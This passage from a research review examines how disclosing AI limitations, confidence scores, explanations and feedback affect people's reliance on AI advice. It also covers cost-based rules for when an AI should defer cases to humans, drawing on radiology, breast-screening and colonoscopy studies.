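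The developer or the bank can do more, because they have the records of many cases and can measure the gap, retrain the program or stop using it for some decisions. A warning can help while they work on the problem, but it is a poor substitute for any of these steps.

A usable message would have to state which group the system errs against, in which direction and by how much, and what the user should do about it. Research on health warnings supports telling users what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond.

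For the loan program, the message beside a rejection could be: "About one in seven of this program's rejections in group B is wrong, compared with one in 22 in group A. Check the applicant's recent income before you confirm." None of these experiments tested a message with all these parts.

The figures must also match the current version of the program. Gaba and colleagues, whom Vicente and Matute cite, found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. If the developer fixes the loan program but leaves the old message in place, officers may overturn sound decisions.

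## Does disclosure help people tell good advice from bad?

A useful disclosure should lead people to reject a system's wrong answers and still accept its right ones. Designers usually try to do this with a confidence score or an explanation beside each answer. On average across many experiments, neither has improved how well people and AI perform together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g, like d, is measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

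Where people were better than the AI at the task, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People got 81% of bird pictures right alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews.

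Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between experiments that showed confidence scores or explanations and those that didn't, and they suggest that researchers give these features less attention. That may go too far, because their analysis compares different experiments with each other and mixes good scores and explanations with poor ones. They also suspect that some features matter only in combination, but they had too few studies to check.

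### Explanations with and without feedback

Explanations and feedback may be one such combination. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice.

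| What participants received | Results pooled | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Synergy was clearly negative in experiments that provided explanations without feedback. In experiments that provided both explanations and feedback, synergy tended to be positive, but the interval includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

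Berger and colleagues propose that people have to learn how useful an explanation is. Suppose a skin-lesion program highlights the area that its diagnosis was based on. Without learning the true diagnoses, users can judge only whether the highlighted area looks sensible. If they do learn them, they may notice after a few dozen cases that the program is usually wrong when it highlights hair or a shadow, and they can then treat such highlights as a warning.

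Evidence from a trivia tournament fits this account. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed. Features such as quotations and surface similarity to the question made people trust an explanation, but different features, such as coherent reasoning, predicted a right answer. People who judge explanations by how convincing they seem will therefore often accept wrong ones. The teams' error rate on one type of question fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament, although practice may not be the only reason.

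The evidence for the effect of feedback is correlational because no study in the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, pay people differently or use a better AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effect never changed. This rules out some simple alternative explanations, but not differences that nobody recorded. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results.

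A more direct test was less encouraging. Ahn and colleagues (2024) studied interpretable models and outcome feedback in a single experiment, and *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports that both had only modest effects on performance.

Feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs. A loan officer finds out years later whether an approved applicant repaid, and never finds out whether a rejected one would have. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback makes it harder to learn.

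### Explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy

People tend to trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This is weak by the paper's thresholds, and it means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

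A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust in it, so higher trust is an odd goal for an explanation. A positive average correlation therefore can't show whether people's trust became more accurate. The analysis also doesn't cover the quality of people's decisions.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy and confidence before they saw the AI's answer, after they saw it, and after they also saw an explanation. Accuracy rose to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, while confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told participants that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, so people were rejecting a lot of advice that was probably good. The sample was small, about 27 people, judging by the test statistics.

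A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, incorrect explanations of correct advice led people to infer flawed ways of doing the task. People and the AI performed worse together, and people understood the procedure less well afterwards. Telling users how accurate the advice is wouldn't alert them to this problem, because the advice was correct.

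Some explanations do help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report that people performed better when the AI explained its predictions. They reasoned that people who can't see how an AI reached a prediction have trouble checking it against their own knowledge of the field. In the trivia tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made people 12% more likely to drop a wrong answer. In both cases, people could compare the explanation with what they already knew, which a layperson reading an explanation of a medical diagnosis may not be able to do.

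### Showing confidence case by case

A confidence score differs from a general warning because it marks some answers as more doubtful than others. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each individual, such as age and occupation, along with the share of people with each attribute who earned more than that amount. Some were also told how many times out of ten an AI model was correct on similar individuals. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's actual accuracy.

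People trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to delegate the decision without seeing its prediction, but their accuracy didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of showing confidence depends on whether people know something that makes up for the AI's errors. In this study, people and the model drew on much the same information, so cases that were hard for the model were probably hard for people too. In the 100-case example, the cue on doubtful cases likewise helped only because the user was better than the AI at those cases.

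The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. In a second experiment, explanations of single predictions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration.

The trivia tournament had the opposite problem. The organizers designed questions so that people and AI would have different strengths, and teams of people and AI did better than either alone. But when people and AI disagreed, using the AI's reported confidence to choose between their answers was hardly better than tossing a coin. In one game, an AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a colorful top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence that AI for the rest of the game.

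### Telling people where the AI is weak

Another approach is to tell people what kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that this improved joint performance when an operator managed a changing process with AI support. Berger and colleagues cite this work when they argue that such guidance should help most where people and AI are good at different cases.

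Behzad and colleagues tested the idea with 272 people and another income task, with a threshold of $80,000. They trained a second, simpler model to predict where the main model would be wrong. The second model grouped the individuals whose income was being judged and reported how often the main model was right for similar individuals. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

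| What participants saw | Share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Their averages were also above the AI's own 80%, which would be slight synergy, but Behzad and colleagues did not test that comparison.

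The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with a low score, a useful warning, and four with a high score, which was misleading. The next table gives the odds of following the AI relative to those of people who saw only its predictions. Someone who follows advice 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and doubling the odds to 6 to 1 means following it 86% of the time. Asterisks mark significant differences.

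| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 times* | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Confidence score | 2.1 times* | 0.6 times* | 2.8 times* |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times* | 0.6 times* | 1.9 times* |

Both kinds of case-level score made people more likely to accept right advice and less likely to accept wrong advice with a low score, but much more likely to accept wrong advice with a high score. People followed the scores, so the scores helped only as far as they were accurate. The general accuracy statement seems to have raised reliance by a similar amount on every kind of case, although only the effect on right advice was significant. Participants' reported trust did not differ between the groups.

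Rechkemmer and Yin found no such effect on reliance, but they compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only lower ones. Behzad and colleagues looked at how people treated different cases from the same model.

A real product might also warn less accurately. The model that predicted errors was right only 66% of the time. If it were equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, then in 100 cases from an AI with 80% accuracy, it would flag about 13 of the 20 wrong answers and 27 of the 80 right ones. About 67% of its warnings would be false alarms, so users would gain from them only if they were right on more than about 67% of the flagged cases themselves.

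### Making people decide first

Some designs make people think before they accept an AI's advice, without adding any information about the AI. For example, people may have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call these designs cognitive forcing functions and report that they can reduce overreliance. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the few interventions with a positive effect on appropriate reliance. They list displayed uncertainty and two common types of explanation as having no effect.

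Committing to an answer first probably helps because people can then compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement shows them that one of the two is wrong, though not which one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered people's odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by 42%. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but it makes a confident mistake harder to correct.

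The trivia teams also had to answer before they saw suggestions from their two AI teammates. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time, and strong teams were especially prone to this. Teams missed correct AI suggestions more often than they gave up their own correct answers (3.9% of opportunities, compared with 1.7%). Underreliance was therefore the more urgent problem for them, and answering first can make it worse.

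### Support that adapts to the user's trust

A person who trusts an AI too much needs a different message from one who trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore tested an AI that adjusted its behavior to the user's current level of trust. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence score, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

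Doctors' trust in the AI going into a case predicted what they did when they disagreed with it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. All of them had committed to a diagnosis first, but this was not enough to prevent either error.

In the adaptive version, the AI added reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons it could be wrong when trust was above 8. The second message, a counter-explanation, is a disclosure about a single answer, such as "I believe it is bronchitis, but it is possible that…". The table shows the range of effects across three settings, compared with an AI that never added either message. Inappropriate reliance is the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted.

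| User's trust | What the AI added | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for its answer | 9–38% lower | 10–19% higher |
| Above 8 | Reasons it could be wrong | 19–36% lower | 8–20% higher |

The headline figures, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, are the best results in this table. They apply only to cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed and the user's trust was low or high. The gains were smaller across all disagreements.

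Showing the same explanations on every case worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy, and constant counter-explanations sometimes left highly trusting people worse off than no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations came across many misleading ones and stopped valuing them, or read them less closely.

They also tested ten-second delays. A forced wait after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, had little effect, and the AI did no extra reasoning during that time.

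A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive support and 58.4% without. With the support, people rejected 44% of right answers when their trust was low, compared with 65% without it, and accepted 42% of wrong answers when their trust was high, compared with 56%.

These results are less certain than they look because each group had only 20 or 30 people, and those with extreme trust supplied most of the data. The support could also change people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may have involved different people and questions from those in another. People and the AI were about equally accurate in these experiments. If an AI is much more accurate than its user, high trust may be justified, and giving the user reasons to doubt it could lower accuracy.

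The system also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every case, which few people would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction record, and none was reliable. They recommend telling users that the AI is tracking their trust, since a company could use the same technique to manipulate people. Tracking trust would also let a company reassure only doubtful users, which would help it sell a bad system as well as a good one.

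### An instruction to be skeptical

The simplest disclosure is a request to stay critical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this kind of request in four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted 216 images, either into real and AI-generated pictures or into two types of abstract shape. In a later session they sorted the same images with advice from a mock AI. Its advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks before recovering.

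All participants read that the AI was very good but could make errors. In half the conditions, they also read advice to stay cautious, watch for errors and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

| | Neutral instruction | Skeptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Correct decisions | 79.4% | 79.2% |

The last row follows from the counts in the paper. The differences are tiny, and Peters and Scharlau found no evidence that the instruction changed how often people accepted advice. In a more sensitive analysis that accounted for how well each person did alone, skeptical participants gained slightly less from right advice. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but the description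 in their discussion, no change with a small tendency to worsen, fits the data better. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit.

Participants received the instruction only once, before the task. Peters and Scharlau note that a reminder that stays visible, like the one in the classroom study by Bo and colleagues, might do more. But the instruction also gave people no way to tell which advice to doubt. The mock AI showed no confidence scores or explanations, so skeptical participants, like everyone else, could only look at the image again.

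### Which disclosures are selective?

A disclosure is selective if it lowers reliance mainly where the AI is wrong. How selective it must be depends on how good the AI is. On a question with two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer and rejecting right advice gives the wrong one. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, and a disclosure lowers acceptance of right advice by a and of wrong advice by b. Then

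change in accuracy = (1 − p) × b − p × a

General warnings become riskier as AI improves, because more of the advice people might reject is right. If the AI is right half the time, disclosure helps as long as it lowers acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the drop for wrong advice must be more than four times as large, and at 95%, more than 19 times. The skeptical instruction lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 1.8 percentage points and of right advice by 0.7. The first drop was only about two and a half times the second, and the mock AI was right on 80% of cases, so accuracy fell slightly.

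The disclosures that best helped people tell good advice from bad gave information about the particular case. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, showing scores made people less likely to accept flagged errors and more likely to accept correct advice, but errors with high scores became harder to catch. Counter-explanations for highly trusting users reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance as much. In the puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues studied, an exact description of the AI's move also helped people tell good advice from bad.

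In the same puzzle, hedges placed according to a weak signal made people rely less on right and wrong answers alike. A skeptical instruction did the same, to the extent that it had any effect. An overall accuracy figure appears to make people rely more on every answer, including the wrong ones.

A general warning can still help people tell good advice from bad when they can check the answers themselves, as they could with the tissue samples that Vicente and Matute used. In the image tasks, people working alone were right only about two-thirds of the time, so telling them to rely on their own judgment was of little help.

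## When should the system decide, and when should it pass the case to a person?

In nearly all the experiments on disclosure, a person made the final decision on every case. A system that can estimate its own confidence can instead decide some cases alone and pass the rest to people. This saves people's time, but designers need a rule for how confident the system must be before it decides a case alone.

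### The basic rule

The system should pass a case to a person when the expected loss from its own answer is greater than the expected loss from the person's answer plus the cost of the person's time. The idea of deferral goes back to 1970, when C. K. Chow studied classifiers that could decline to answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace later research on deferral to that work.

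Let p be the probability that the AI is right, h the probability that the person is wrong, C the cost of an error and t the cost of the person's time. The AI should pass the case when

(1 − p) × C > h × C + t

Dividing by C and rearranging gives

p < 1 − h − t/C

Suppose an error costs 100, the person is wrong 5% of the time, and their time costs 2 per case. The AI should decide when its confidence is above 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. At 90% confidence, the AI's expected loss is 10, while passing the case costs 5 + 2 = 7, so the person should decide. At 95%, the AI's expected loss is 5, so it should keep the case. At 94%, the AI should still keep the case even though the person is slightly more accurate, because the improvement is worth 1 and the person's time costs 2.

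The threshold rises with the stakes, from 0.85 at an error cost of 20 to 0.948 at an error cost of 1,000. It never exceeds 1 − h, however high the stakes, because above that point the person is more likely than the system to get the case wrong.

The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose missing a disease counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 50, and passing a case still as 7. If the AI puts the chance of disease at 10%, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 10, so it should pass the case. If it puts the chance at 90%, answering "diseased" has an expected loss of 5, so it should answer. The AI is 90% sure in both cases, but it should pass only the first. With these losses, it should pass every case in which it puts the chance of disease between 7% and 86%.

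Bondi and colleagues used a rule of this kind to sort photos from motion-triggered wildlife cameras into those with and without animals. They looked for the range of AI scores that gave the highest overall accuracy without passing too many photos to people. On past data, the AI alone was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. Choosing perfectly between the two for each photo would have given 99.4%. They chose to pass 1% of photos to people.

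### Overconfidence

The rule works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence on 100 cases but gets only 80 right. The rule leaves all 100 with the AI, for a total loss of 2,000, compared with 700 if it had passed them to a person. Underconfidence also increases losses. An AI that is right 99% of the time but reports 90% confidence will pass on cases at a loss of 7 each, when its own expected loss was 1.

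Current models can be this far off, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on the questions about financial documents. With a threshold of 0.93, most of its answers would not have gone to a person.

Rescaling the confidence scores or raising the threshold can correct a predictable error, but neither helps if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, as with GPT-4.1 in the puzzle. The rule will then pass nearly every case to a person, or almost none.

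### The person's error rate on the cases passed

The error rate h should be the person's rate on the cases passed to them, because their overall rate may not hold on cases the AI finds hard, as in the 100-case example. If someone is wrong 5% of the time overall but 20% of the time on the cases passed to them, the right threshold for those cases is 1 − 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.78. A system that uses the overall rate will set the threshold at 0.93 and pass on a case when it is 85% confident, raising the expected loss from 15 to 22.

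Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how well people do on such cases. They gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. An AI scored how likely each cause was. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

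For conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians working without it chose the right treatment 62% of the time, an error rate (h) of 0.38. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions lowered their accuracy to 50%. Hiding those predictions recovered only part of the loss.

The deferral message also changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. They failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred, but perhaps some still took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

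An estimate of h from before the AI was introduced can therefore be wrong even for the same clinicians and similar patients. Many evaluations of deferral don't account for this because they combine the AI's answers with old human answers, which people gave without knowing that a machine had passed them the case.

Deferral messages can also help. Bondi and colleagues showed people 80 wildlife photos that the AI had deferred on. Telling them about the deferral without revealing the AI's prediction significantly improved their accuracy. This study differed from the one with clinicians, who saw some predictions for a patient and not others, because the photo AI made only one prediction that could be withheld. A deferral message discloses a limitation in a single case, and designers need to test its wording with the people who will receive it.

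### Learning whom to ask

A single value of h also doesn't account for people being better at some cases than others. Suppose an AI is 90% confident about each of two scans, and radiologists misread 2% of scans like the first and 20% of scans like the second. With the same costs as before, the confidence thresholds are 0.96 and 0.78, so the AI should pass the first scan to a radiologist and decide the second itself.

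Learning to defer trains a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person, using both the correct answers and human experts' answers to the same cases. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the goal as minimizing prediction errors plus the cost of human intervention, the same two terms as in the basic rule. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer to improve both accuracy and fairness.

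According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then showed how to train the predicting and deferring parts of a system together. This lets the AI concentrate on cases that people get wrong, since it doesn't have to be good at cases it will pass to a person.

This requires many expert answers to the same kind of case, which few organizations have. Experts also tire, learn and change jobs, so the estimates go out of date. Researchers have begun to work on this problem, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

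### Should the person see the AI's answer?

The basic rule gives each case to either the AI or a person. Most medical AI instead gives a doctor its prediction and lets the doctor decide. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, a revision of a 2023 working paper) compared these arrangements. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, saw only the X-ray. Many of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

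The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

The average combines two opposite effects. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure.

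Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of their own although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's score, taken alone, would multiply those odds by four. If the score reflects evidence the radiologist hasn't counted, the odds should become 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. If it reflects the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted that evidence, and the chance is still about 20%.

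The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.88, where 1 is the correct weight. With those weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at about 30%, which is too low if the AI found something new and too high if it didn't.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, but counting shared evidence twice can move it in the wrong one. The researchers estimated that this was a risk for 22.5% of assessments, and seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate on those.

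Agarwal and colleagues then applied a version of the basic rule, calculating for each AI prediction whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's prediction would give the lowest total cost. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs much more, radiologists should take about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

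This conclusion depends on how people currently use the predictions. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would be to show them the AI's prediction on every case they received. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000. Training might help radiologists combine the evidence better, but the experiment didn't test it.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists would do as well on selected cases as they did on the experiment's ordinary mix. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people who know a system selected a case might expect it to be easier or harder. The results of Jabbour and colleagues suggest that this matters. An AI newer than CheXpert would probably decide more cases itself. The researchers also caution that their findings may not apply to generative AI.

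Giving each case to only the system or only a person also wastes information when each has some the other lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which two yes/no features determine which of four groups a case belongs to. The machine gets one feature and the expert gets the other, so neither can reliably identify the group alone, and a system that only chooses between them can't solve the problem.

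Radiology is partly like this task, since the doctor knows the patient's history. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, combining the radiologist's estimate with the AI's in a formula gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. A hospital could have radiologists record an estimate before a program combines it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues leave this for future work because radiologists might adjust their reports strategically if they knew how a program would use them.

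### Breast screening with one reader or two

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested another way to divide the work. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after first looking at the scan without the marks.

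*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. The table shows where radiologists found cancers in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
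| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The main question was whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The table also includes detection and workload figures for the full trial from José Daniel Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

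| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with the AI. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI met that standard. This result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although the improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial also didn't measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. In the safety analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding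 tissue, with the AI and 38 without it. Some of these might never have become dangerous.

The AI in this trial allocated radiologists' attention, but at least one radiologist read every scan, and radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests. The radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores, unlike in the separation that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Lång and colleagues showed the scores hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

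The two studies are compatible, because MASAI had no group in which radiologists worked without seeing the scores. It also used a different AI. MASAI changed the number of readers, the information they saw and the marks on the scans together, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

### Could the AI clear the low-risk scans alone?

Some researchers would go further. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) cites studies suggesting that AI could identify up to half of screening mammograms as almost certainly normal, with no need for human review. MASAI didn't test this, but its safety analysis allows a rough estimate of the risk.

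Radiologists read about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found. Lång and colleagues assume 50 readings an hour, so each of those cancers took about 100 hours of radiologists' time. Under the basic rule, a person should keep reading these scans if finding one more cancer is worth more than 100 hours of a radiologist's work. A screening program could reasonably decide either way, depending on what else its radiologists would do with the time.

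*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) found that halving the time spent reading screening mammograms would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centers. Each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the radiologists have many other duties.

AI can already decide alone elsewhere in medicine. The same review by José Daniel Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI checked for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. The AI caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting the targets set in advance with the US regulator.

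### People left with only the hard cases

A system that handles the easy cases itself leaves people with harder work. If the AI in MASAI had cleared all scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have seen about 26 cancers per 1,000 scans instead of six. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that such a workload could increase fatigue and errors. Radiologists who rarely see normal scans could also lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn this. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) likewise argues that reading many normal scans in a row helps radiologists recalibrate.

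These predictions are plausible, but no one has tested them directly. MASAI can't show whether they are right, because its radiologists still read all the easy scans once. If they are right, h will rise after the system goes into use, and the threshold will need to change.

The chest X-ray paper suggests more frequent breaks and adding randomly chosen normal scans to radiologists' lists. If radiologists don't know which of these scans the AI would have handled alone, comparing their answers with the AI's would also help the hospital check whether the AI's confidence is still calibrated. The hospital can't check this using cases that no person sees.

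### Loss of skill

Passing fewer cases to people also gives them less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are when they have to step in, which she called an irony of automation.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopy. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that continuous exposure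 to such tools can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused".

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections that critics have raised. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and it didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

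A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
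| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. A system that passes some cases to a person stays in use, so the Polish study is closer to that situation. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did few examinations in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

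Neither study tested deferral, since doctors performed every examination, with or without help. Under deferral, doctors would get no practice on the cases the AI kept but would work unaided on the others. This might preserve their skills better than constant assistance does, but no study here has compared the two.

The basic rule considers one case at a time, so it leaves out the effect of practice on people's skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyzes this tradeoff over time. Giving work to a person who is less accurate than the AI lowers accuracy now but builds the skill that an organization needs when the AI fails.

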